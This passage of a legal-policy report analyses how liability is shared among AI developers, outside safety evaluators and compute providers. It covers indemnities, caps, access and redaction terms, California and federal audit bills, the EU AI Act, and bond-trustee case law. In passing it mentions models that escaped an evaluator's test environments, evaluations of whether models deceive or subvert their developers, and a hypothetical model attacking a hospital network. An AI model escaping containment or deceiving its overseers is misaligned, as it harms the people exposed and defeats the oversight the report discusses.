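Suppose that the developer is solvent and has promised to indemnify the evaluator for any claim arising from the test. The owner can still collect $200 million, but the developer bears the evaluator's $60 million as well as its own $120 million, for a total of $180 million, and the evaluator bears nothing. With several liability, the indemnity might help the owner too. The owner can collect the full $200 million if the developer must pay claims on the evaluator's behalf, but still gets $150 million if the developer must only reimburse what the evaluator has already paid.

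Suppose instead there is no indemnity, but the contract caps the evaluator's liability to the developer at $2 million. The developer pays the owner $200 million and recovers $20 million from the compute provider. If the cap covers this kind of claim and a court enforces it, the developer can recover only $2 million from the evaluator, even though the evaluator has $10 million. The developer bears the remaining $178 million.

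| Arrangement | Owner collects | Developer bears | Evaluator bears | Compute provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $150 million | $120 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Joint and several liability | $200 million | $170 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Joint and several, developer insolvent | $200 million | $0 | $10 million | $190 million |
| Joint and several, developer indemnifies evaluator | $200 million | $180 million | $0 | $20 million |
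| Joint and several, $2 million cap between evaluator and developer | $200 million | $178 million | $2 million | $20 million |

Neither the indemnity nor the cap reduces the owner's claim, because the owner didn't agree to them. The compute provider didn't agree to the cap either, so if the owner collected everything from the provider, the provider could claim the evaluator's full share from the evaluator. An evaluator with a $2 million cap could therefore lose more than $2 million.

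The compute provider may have its own indemnity, like the one in Google's terms. If the developer is solvent, the indemnity could pass the provider's $20 million on to the developer. It would be worthless if the developer were bankrupt, which is when the provider faces the $190 million.

### What developers and evaluators have announced

Developers and evaluators have disclosed more about the contract terms that govern access and publication than about the financial terms. Terms on access and publication can still affect liability, because a court will want to know what an evaluator could see and was free to say.

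*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's earliest work for developers, on GPT-4 and Claude, as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform decisions about release. According to the post, people should not regard METR as having audited either model. This disclaimer would make it harder for an investor to claim to have reasonably relied on an audit by METR.

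The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 is much more open. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic still generally tries to share those details when there is a strong enough reason. The six work under binding agreements and don't share their work with the rest of METR, including colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

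Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

These terms have mixed effects on METR's legal position. Greater access makes it harder for METR to excuse an error by arguing that Anthropic hid evidence, unless that evidence was in an excluded category. Because METR controls its conclusions, it can't blame Anthropic for their wording. But the right to object to redactions gives METR some protection by letting it tell readers about the gap, since a report can mislead by leaving out something important even if every sentence in it is true.

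Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR is the only evaluator in the third and highest tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

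METR published its next major report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November under different terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers which findings depended on the redacted information. The report included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

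Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this review had started well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Even if those reasons may justify keeping evidence from the public, a claimant might still obtain it, because courts can usually order a party to disclose confidential documents, often on condition that only the lawyers and experts in the case see them.

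OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

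Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation that the information is correct. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An attestation resembles a warranty because it identifies who vouched for a fact. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system covers every internal use of a model, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this. If the claim then proves false, Apollo can show that it relied on OpenAI's attestation, which would be a much better defence than a note of a conversation with an engineer.

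The scope of the work also affects liability. Apollo will test four stated claims, including that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends designing evaluations this way, to verify or disprove developers' claims. A list of claims, like a stated assurance level, makes it harder to blame Apollo for a failure the list does not cover. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, so an outside investor or customer would find it difficult to show that Goodfire meant the work to guide them.

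| Arrangement | Developer's control over publication | What the evaluator can disclose about that control |
|---|---|---|
| METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude | Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it | METR had no right to publish its findings |
| Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio | Anthropic must approve publication | Not announced |
| Anthropic's second tier | Anthropic can redact | The evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
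| Anthropic's third tier, METR | Anthropic can redact within narrow, agreed categories | METR can publicly challenge redactions |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | METR could disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them |
| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions and decline to attest to staff statements | Apollo can explain how either one limits its conclusions |

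### What remains confidential

No developer or evaluator appears to have published a complete evaluation agreement. Their announcements describe who can see and publish what, but do not disclose any liability caps, indemnities or insurance requirements. So outsiders can't tell whether METR would have to reimburse Anthropic for a leak, or whether Anthropic would pay METR's lawyers if a shareholder sued over a report. Irregular's contracts with the four developers whose models escaped its test environments may determine who pays for the investigations and any compensation to victims, but those contracts also appear to be private.

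Other sources give few details of the contracts. Reuters saw a contract that can prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had helped METR negotiate a pilot programme of risk assessments with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, under which METR prepared a private report for each company. The firm did not publish the agreements. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the organisation's policy of assigning information about access, funding and its relationships with developers to one of six levels of confidentiality.

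The good reasons for keeping model secrets and security details private don't apply to most liability clauses. Publishing a clause that caps an evaluator's liability at $2 million, for example, would show how much the evaluator stands to lose to its client by being careless, without helping a rival train a model.

### Bargaining power

A large cloud company can refuse to accept unlimited liability for a customer's model, because it has many other customers. An evaluator may have only a few possible clients, all of which can decide what the evaluator sees. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe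 all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

METR has been unusually candid about this pressure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) disclosed that METR had offered developers a way to withdraw quietly (a "silent exit") and had objected to redactions only when it had strong reasons. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, but it stood by its conclusions. METR and Redwood likewise told readers that, when making drafting and redaction decisions in the Hugging Face investigation, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

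These choices could hurt an evaluator in court, where a victim's lawyer would ask whether it had left out a warning in order to keep its access. Its defence would be stronger if it had published its reasons. METR did something similar in March, when it saw the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks. It assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them (METR, 2026).

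The same pressure could affect the financial terms. Suppose a developer asks a small evaluator to indemnify it, with no cap, for every outside claim connected with a test. In the steelworks case, the evaluator could then owe the developer up to $200 million, even though it was only 30% at fault and has $10 million. The promise would bankrupt the evaluator without giving the developer much protection. A cloud company's lawyers would probably reject such a clause, but an evaluator that needs access to a new model before the model's release next month might sign it.

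Even a standard liability cap can work badly for a nonprofit evaluator. METR, for example, is funded by donations, though developers also give it model access and free usage. If an evaluator charges its client nothing, a cap equal to the fees paid in the past year is zero. The client may then demand a fixed cap instead, and the evaluator could risk millions of dollars in return for only access.

Some evaluators have more leverage than this suggests. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford lawyers and can survive losing a client. Capable evaluators are also scarce, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges. Developers that have publicly promised independent evaluation need at least some evaluators to accept their terms. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic's negotiations with some evaluators had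 evolved by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's findings.

Newer evaluators are less likely to get such terms. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before, while they learn how its models operate. Negotiators have also discussed barring evaluators from working at one developer while embedded at another. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but an evaluator with one client has much more to lose by refusing that client's terms. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. If several evaluators insisted on the same minimum terms, including a cap on what they owe developers, a developer would find it harder to replace one that refused to sign without them.

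## What duties do AI laws and bills place on evaluators?

METR and Apollo Research took on most of their duties by contract. Legislatures have started to add others, either by setting conditions for evaluators or by requiring developers to hire them. California has enacted conditions for auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, and Connecticut is piloting independent verification organisations (IVOs). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits nationwide and license the organisations that do the most demanding ones.

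The table shows how the other main schemes compared in late November 2026.

| Scheme | Status | Who must hire an evaluator | What the evaluator must do | Who receives its report | If the evaluator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted; takes effect January 2027, with state procedures due by January 2028 | Nobody | Meet the criteria for an IVO; report yearly on its methods and funding | State agency and legislature | Suspension or loss of designation |
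| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from January 2029 | Nobody | Register, stay independent, sign a statement that the audit followed the law | The audited company | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | In force for the bodies; duties on high-risk systems start later | Makers of certain high-risk systems | Check the system, issue or withdraw a certificate, carry insurance | The maker; national authorities learn of refusals and withdrawals | Fines; loss of designation |
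| EU AI Act, appointed experts | In force | Nobody; the Commission appoints them | Evaluate a general-purpose model for the Commission | The Commission | No specific penalty |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, but voluntary | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | Test the model for systemic risks | The developer | No penalty under the Code |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | Proposed | Large frontier developers | Audit compliance with the developer's own framework each year | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy | No penalty in the section |
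| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Proposed | Very large frontier developers | Assess at least every six months whether safeguards are adequate | Commerce Department and developer, simultaneously | Loss of licence |
| California expert group | Recommended; needs legislation | Major frontier developers | Test and verify throughout development | State regulators, unredacted | Loss of licence |

### California regulates auditors first

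Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency can designate an AI auditor as an IVO if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the scheme voluntary, and a developer can release a model without hiring an IVO.

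An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's own methods, funding and governance, so legislators may not learn from it whether a particular developer's safeguards work.

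By 1 January 2028, the agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The procedures must take into account conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor documentation, failures to follow appropriate standards, cybersecurity lapses and any other conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. SB 813 sets no fines for IVOs, but it lets a court treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

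In September Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must publish the application requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. If it starts designating IVOs then but doesn't settle the procedures for suspending them until 2028, the first IVOs could operate for months without those procedures in place.

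AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor must put its registration number on its advertisements and give the audited company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. It can't take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't retaliate against whistleblowing employees. The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate auditors, remove them and refer them to the Attorney General.

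An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor may be able to start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends.

Many evaluators may not have to register. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes checking whether a developer has followed its published safety framework, as California's SB 53 requires, but probably not testing whether a model can write a computer virus, because no state law limits that ability. Licensed accountants who do covered audits are exempt from some of AB 1405's requirements if they meet certain conditions, and their regulator, the California Board of Accountancy,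 investigates complaints that the agency passes on.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. For now, California has written rules for auditors but does not require any developer to use one.

### Two examinations under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote on it in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

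The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts frontier developers by size. A developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It is "very large" if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. All large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones would also need continuing assessment by a licensed IVO.

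Each large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Under section 4(c), an auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor would sign the report to certify the results. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on its findings.

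The auditor would have a right of access to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, but the developer could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the premises. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Under section 5, an IVO would have to decide whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model's hacking ability before release, but allows release unless the model can shut down a national power grid. If the developer runs the promised test, it passes its compliance audit, but the IVO would have to consider whether a model that can shut down one city's grid is safe enough to release.

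Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. METR can measure what a model can do, and Apollo can test whether it deceives its developer, but neither has a recognised method for weighing faster drug research against a 1-in-10,000 chance of a deadly attack. The Commerce Department could narrow the problem by regulation, since it must set minimum requirements for assessments. Otherwise two competent IVOs could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, and it would be hard to show that either had been careless.

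### The IVO's deadlines

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those involved in the developer's internal use of models. The IVO would choose how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. It would send each report simultaneously to the developer and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer therefore couldn't hold back an unwelcome report, though the bill doesn't prevent the IVO from showing the developer a draft.

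The person in charge of the assessment would certify that the report was accurate and omitted no material information, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work complied with the regulations. The wording on accuracy has no exception for what the signer didn't know. It would also be hard to reconcile with METR's decision to leave some unflattering claims out of its *Frontier Risk Report*, because an IVO that did the same would have to be sure that none of the omitted claims was material. The IVO would also have to describe any limits on its access that affected the work.

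The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The developer would send that opinion to the Under Secretary, with a summary of the main findings, within 30 days of receiving the original report. The IVO could therefore make mistakes in judging the plan as well as in identifying the problems.

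An IVO would also have to correct its conclusions. Suppose it reports on 1 March that a model's safeguards against cyberattacks are adequate. On 10 April, one of its engineers finds a way around them, and on 14 April the IVO decides that its March conclusion no longer holds. It would have until 21 April to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. If it sent the report on 21 April, the developer would have until 28 April to respond to the IVO, which would have a week to give its opinion on the response. The developer would have to send both the response and the opinion to the Under Secretary by 12 May.

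The same seven-day limit would apply if the IVO decided that its recommended fixes were no longer adequate, or that something the developer had told the Under Secretary was no longer true. An ordinary evaluator's contract may end when it delivers the report, so the duty to keep a conclusion up to date is one of the bill's largest additions.

If the IVO determined that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, or a final order lasting up to 90 days and renewable on a new finding. The IVO couldn't stop the model, and section 5 doesn't require it to warn anyone else at risk, such as a hospital whose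 network the model is attacking.

Both deadlines start when the IVO makes its own determination. In the example, the engineer made the discovery on 10 April, but the seven days began on the 14th. Some delay is reasonable, because a surprising test result may be an error. But an IVO worried about losing a client could keep "reviewing" the result for a month without missing the deadline. A regulation could prevent this by requiring an IVO to tell the Under Secretary about credible evidence within a fixed time, even if it is still checking the result.

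An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment but would remain fully responsible for it. If it hired a company like Irregular to build a test environment and the company left an internet connection open, the IVO would still have to answer to the Under Secretary for the mistake. The subcontractor would owe the same statutory duties for its part of the work, but it might not have a licence to lose, so the IVO would face the greater regulatory risk.

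### What an IVO could lose

The fines in section 5 apply to developers. A developer that withheld records from its IVO for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, because each day is a separate violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million. An IVO would owe no fine under the section for sending its supplemental report 30 days late. The bill also forbids an IVO to knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission, but sets no fine for doing so. Knowingly lying to a federal agency can already be a crime, however.

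The sanctions on IVOs are in section 3, which tells the Under Secretary to write licensing regulations within 180 days of the bill becoming law. These would have to list findings that require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence, including that:

- the IVO's plan, which it submitted to get the licence, was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work;
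- it was no longer independent of the AI industry;
- its methods had become obsolete;
- it had failed to comply with its obligations under section 5;
- a model it had verified didn't meet the standard for acceptable safeguards.

The last of these is much harsher than negligence law, under which reasonable care is a complete defence. An IVO could avoid revocation only by showing that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. An IVO that had worked carefully would still lose its licence for missing a flaw nobody could have found.

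This could encourage IVOs to report every conceivable weakness, but a warning protects an IVO only if the recommended fixes would have been adequate. A recommendation to "monitor for unexpected behaviour" would probably not be enough. An IVO could therefore recommend far more expensive safeguards than it thought necessary, since the developer would pay for them.

Revocation is also poorly suited to small mistakes. Read literally, the bill treats one late report as a failure to comply with section 5. The bill also calls for rules on corrective action, so the regulations could let an IVO correct minor breaches before it faces revocation. Without such rules, if the country had only three licensed IVOs, the Under Secretary might overlook even serious breaches, because revoking a licence could leave a developer with nobody to hire. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report each year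 on the number of IVOs and whether they had enough capacity.

The licence matters even more because the bill would make a licensed IVO immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The compliance auditor under section 4(c) would not have this immunity, or a licence that could be revoked. The penalties in section 4 apply to developers, so a careless compliance auditor would be liable mainly under its contract and ordinary tort law.

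### Insurance and fines in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can directly fine notified bodies, the evaluators that national authorities designate to check products before they go on sale. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a body's worldwide annual turnover for breaching the main rules on its independence, competence and subcontracting. Authorities can also restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. Like an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, a notified body is fully responsible for its subcontractors' work.

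It must also carry appropriate liability insurance, unless the state where it is based assumes the liability or does the checks itself. The Act doesn't set an amount, so a policy could be far too small for a large accident. But the American schemes, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's licensing section, don't mention insurance at all, so an IVO with $2 million in assets and no policy could meet their express conditions.

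If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the maker fixes the problem in time. A maker that needs a certificate can't lawfully sell the system without one. That requirement gives a notified body more power than an IVO would have, and would make it easier for a victim to prove that a carelessly issued certificate caused an injury.

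Notified bodies have little to do with frontier models. They check some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Makers of most other high-risk systems can assess their own systems. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk under the Act just because it is powerful.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models and can appoint independent experts to evaluate one on its behalf. It might do this if a developer's documents don't show whether the model complies with the Act, or if scientists have warned of a serious risk. The developer has to give access, and the Commission can fine it for refusing. The experts work for the Commission, so the developer can't choose them or decide what they publish.

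Developers of the most capable models can also sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already had a full risk assessment, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it means that the shortage relaxes the duty. The Code binds the developer, and the evaluator's duties still come mostly from its contract.

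### Should evaluators work inside the labs?

In a September order, Newsom asked state agencies and a group of experts whether California should require frontier developers to embed an IVO on site for regular audits, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The outside experts were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later.

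The group wants independent testing to be compulsory, but the published accounts of its recommendations don't mention a duty to work on site. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn state standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings.

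An IVO might be able to do all this remotely, or it might need to work at the company's office. Regulating access instead of location seems sensible, because an evaluator can work in a developer's office and still not see the important files. But an evaluator on site may hear about a problem that nobody has written down.

The duty to give regulators unredacted findings would change more than an office would. If it had applied to METR's heavily redacted November review, the state would have seen the redacted material, and Anthropic could still have protected its secrets from competitors.

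The group also addressed evaluators' dependence on their clients. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The group recommended that the state license IVOs and revoke the licences of those without enough independence or expertise. It also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers. Assigning them would go further than SB 813 or the FRONTIER Act, which let the developer choose the IVO, and would give an evaluator much less reason to please the company it assesses.

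Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool. She compared the present system to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, in which sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding. Another of the federation's proposals would fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors, which might lead developers to buy no more auditing than the law required.

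Compulsory audits could also become a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply with a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that are only for show. A detailed duty would probably help most with what a regulator can verify, such as whether an IVO had access to the unreleased model, and is less likely to make a reluctant company act on subtle criticism.

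The group's recommendations are not binding. California legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

Congress could override much of this state legislation. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing, independent verification or incident reporting. The office names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this provision targets. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive because they regulate auditors and don't require developers to hire one, but registered auditors would have fewer state rules on frontier models to check developers against.

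## Can liability be limited to a list of duties?

Evaluators and compute providers would like to know in advance what they might have to pay for. They can try to settle this with a listed-duties clause, which names every task they agree to do and says they owe nothing else. The clause is meant to make them liable only for doing the listed tasks badly. Whether it does depends on who is suing and who made the list.

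Suppose a developer sells a model that runs the lifts in office buildings. The developer pays an evaluator to test whether the model respects the lifts' weight limits, and the contract lists no other task. The model sometimes opens the doors on one floor while the lift is at another, a fault that nobody has asked the evaluator to look for. A man steps through the doors and falls down the shaft.

If the developer sues, the evaluator can rely on a list of duties that they both agreed to. The developer chose the tests and paid a price based on them, so a court will usually hold the developer to that agreement.

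The list can't take away the injured man's rights, because he never agreed to it, but it may still help the evaluator. Under section 324A of the *Restatement*, liability for careless safety work depends on whether the evaluator took on that work, and the list is good evidence that it never took on any work on the doors. The list would be much less useful if the evaluator had created the danger itself, for example by connecting a hacking model to the internet.

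A legislature can also set the list of duties by statute, which can bind everyone, including the injured person, but a court still has to decide what the list means and whether it is complete.

### The bond trustee

Bond trustees have worked under lists of duties for most of a century. A company that borrows from thousands of bondholders usually appoints a trustee, typically a bank, to hold certain rights on their behalf. The document that sets out the terms of the bonds and the trustee's job is called an indenture. For years the trustee may do little except pass on payments and file certificates. If the borrower stops paying, the bondholders suddenly need somebody to act for all of them. (Trustees of international development funds also work under written lists of duties.)

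Congress passed the Trust Indenture Act in 1939, after the Securities and Exchange Commission found that trustees had often relied on clauses that excused them and done nothing while borrowers got into trouble. Section 315 of the Act, titled *Duties and responsibility of the trustee* in the U.S. Code, sets different duties before and after a default.

Before a default, the trustee is liable only for the duties specifically set out in the indenture. Unless it acts in bad faith, it can rely on the certificates and expert opinions that the indenture requires, but it must check that they meet the indenture's requirements. For example, if the borrower has to send an engineer's certificate of a factory's value, the trustee should notice if the engineer hasn't signed it, but it doesn't have to visit the factory. Since 1990 these terms have applied automatically unless the indenture expressly excludes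 them.

After a default, the trustee must use its powers with the care and skill of a prudent person managing their own affairs. It must also tell bondholders within 90 days about any default it knows of. It can normally withhold this notice if its directors or responsible officers decide in good faith that doing so is in the bondholders' interests, but not if the borrower has missed a payment.

Finally, an indenture can't release the trustee from liability for its own negligence or wilful misconduct. The U.S. Code makes three exceptions. The indenture can still limit the trustee's duties before default to a list. It can protect the trustee from liability for an officer's honest error of judgment, unless the trustee was negligent in finding out the facts. It can also protect the trustee when it follows, in good faith, the instructions of holders of a majority of the bonds.

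An indenture can limit a trustee's duties before a default to a list, even though it can't excuse the trustee's negligence. The trustee is liable if it carelessly skips a check on the list, but it has no duty to make any other check before a default.

### Mortgage-bond trustees after 2008

In the mid-2000s, banks put thousands of mortgages at a time into trusts and sold investors a share of the borrowers' payments. The companies that supplied the mortgages promised that the loans met certain standards and agreed to buy back any that did not. After the 2008 financial crisis, investors sued the trustees for failing to enforce these promises. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the Trust Indenture Act doesn't cover most such trusts, but their contracts usually contain terms similar to the Act's.

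In the leading New York case, the investors were German banks that described their investments as "essentially worthless". Judge Garcia (2023), in *IKB Int'l, S.A. v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.*, wrote for New York's highest court that the trustees of the 25 trusts at issue had no implied contractual duty to enforce the buy-back promises before a default. Any contractual duty to pursue the suppliers during that period had to be written into the contract.

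The investors also sued in tort, but the court dismissed those claims as duplicates of the contract claims, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2023). Otherwise, a client could get around a listed-duties clause by calling a broken promise negligence. The trustees' contracts barred an investor from suing unless holders of at least 25% of the voting rights had first asked the trustee to sue, but the court excused the investors from this step because a trustee can't sue itself.

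Dayton (2023), in *NY Court of Appeals Sharply Curtails Application of the 'Economic Loss Rule'*, explains that the court confined the rule against negligence damages for purely financial loss to product liability cases. A New York evaluator whose client has lost profits therefore can't count on the rule and will depend more on its contract, which may make a list of duties more valuable.

A related case shows how hard it can be to prove that a trustee's wider duties have begun. The German banks sued U.S. Bank in 2015 over 71 trusts. Ten years later, when 20 trusts remained in the case, Justice Patel (2025), in *IKB Intl., S.A. v U.S. Bank, N.A.*, dismissed every claim about the period before a default and most of the claims about the period after one. She dismissed some of the post-default claims, covering more than 60 alleged defaults, because the banks had raised them too late in the case,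 and many of the others because the banks lacked adequate evidence that a default had occurred.

Under these contracts, a default could require written notice or actual knowledge of a particular breach in a particular trust. In five trusts, only written notice counted. U.S. Bank clearly knew of general problems. In 2009 and 2010 it had written to the servicers, the companies that collected the mortgage payments and looked after repossessed houses, about unpaid property taxes and other widespread problems. It also had a spreadsheet listing, according to the banks, more than 2,000 problem properties. Patel held that the letters were too general. The spreadsheet connected eight violations to two of the trusts, but the contracts required the servicer to know about them too, and nothing showed that it did. California had sued U.S. Bank over individual houses, some in these trusts, but the German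 banks had no evidence that a responsible officer at either company had received notice.

The largest investor in another trust came closer when its lawyer wrote to the trustee and the servicer in 2012, naming the trust and three provisions that the servicer had allegedly broken. The contract gave the servicer 60 days to fix a breach, and within that time the servicer denied any material breach. U.S. Bank, the trustee, accepted the denial. It was entitled to do so because no default had yet occurred and its duties were still limited to the list.

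Patel left three disputes for a jury. The first concerned a trust for which a settlement document listed specific addresses. The second was whether a servicer dropped "two or more levels" when its rating fell from "SQ1" to "SQ2-". The third was whether U.S. Bank should have told investors before November 2008 that a trust's losses had passed a limit in June.

Copying these contracts would be dangerous in the lift example, though an evaluator's lawyers might like to do so. If an evaluator had to act only after formal written notice and a 60-day wait, an engineer who saw the doors open onto an empty shaft could stay silent for two months. Unlike the investors, who bought under a document that defined the trustee's job and risked only money, the man in the shaft had no such document and lost much more.

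### The breast-implant certifier

A certifier of medical devices also works from a list of duties, but European law sets that list in order to protect patients. In 2008 Elisabeth Schmitt had breast implants fitted in Germany. Their French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to assess its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone. Schmitt had the implants removed, and since PIP was insolvent, she sued TÜV for €40,000.

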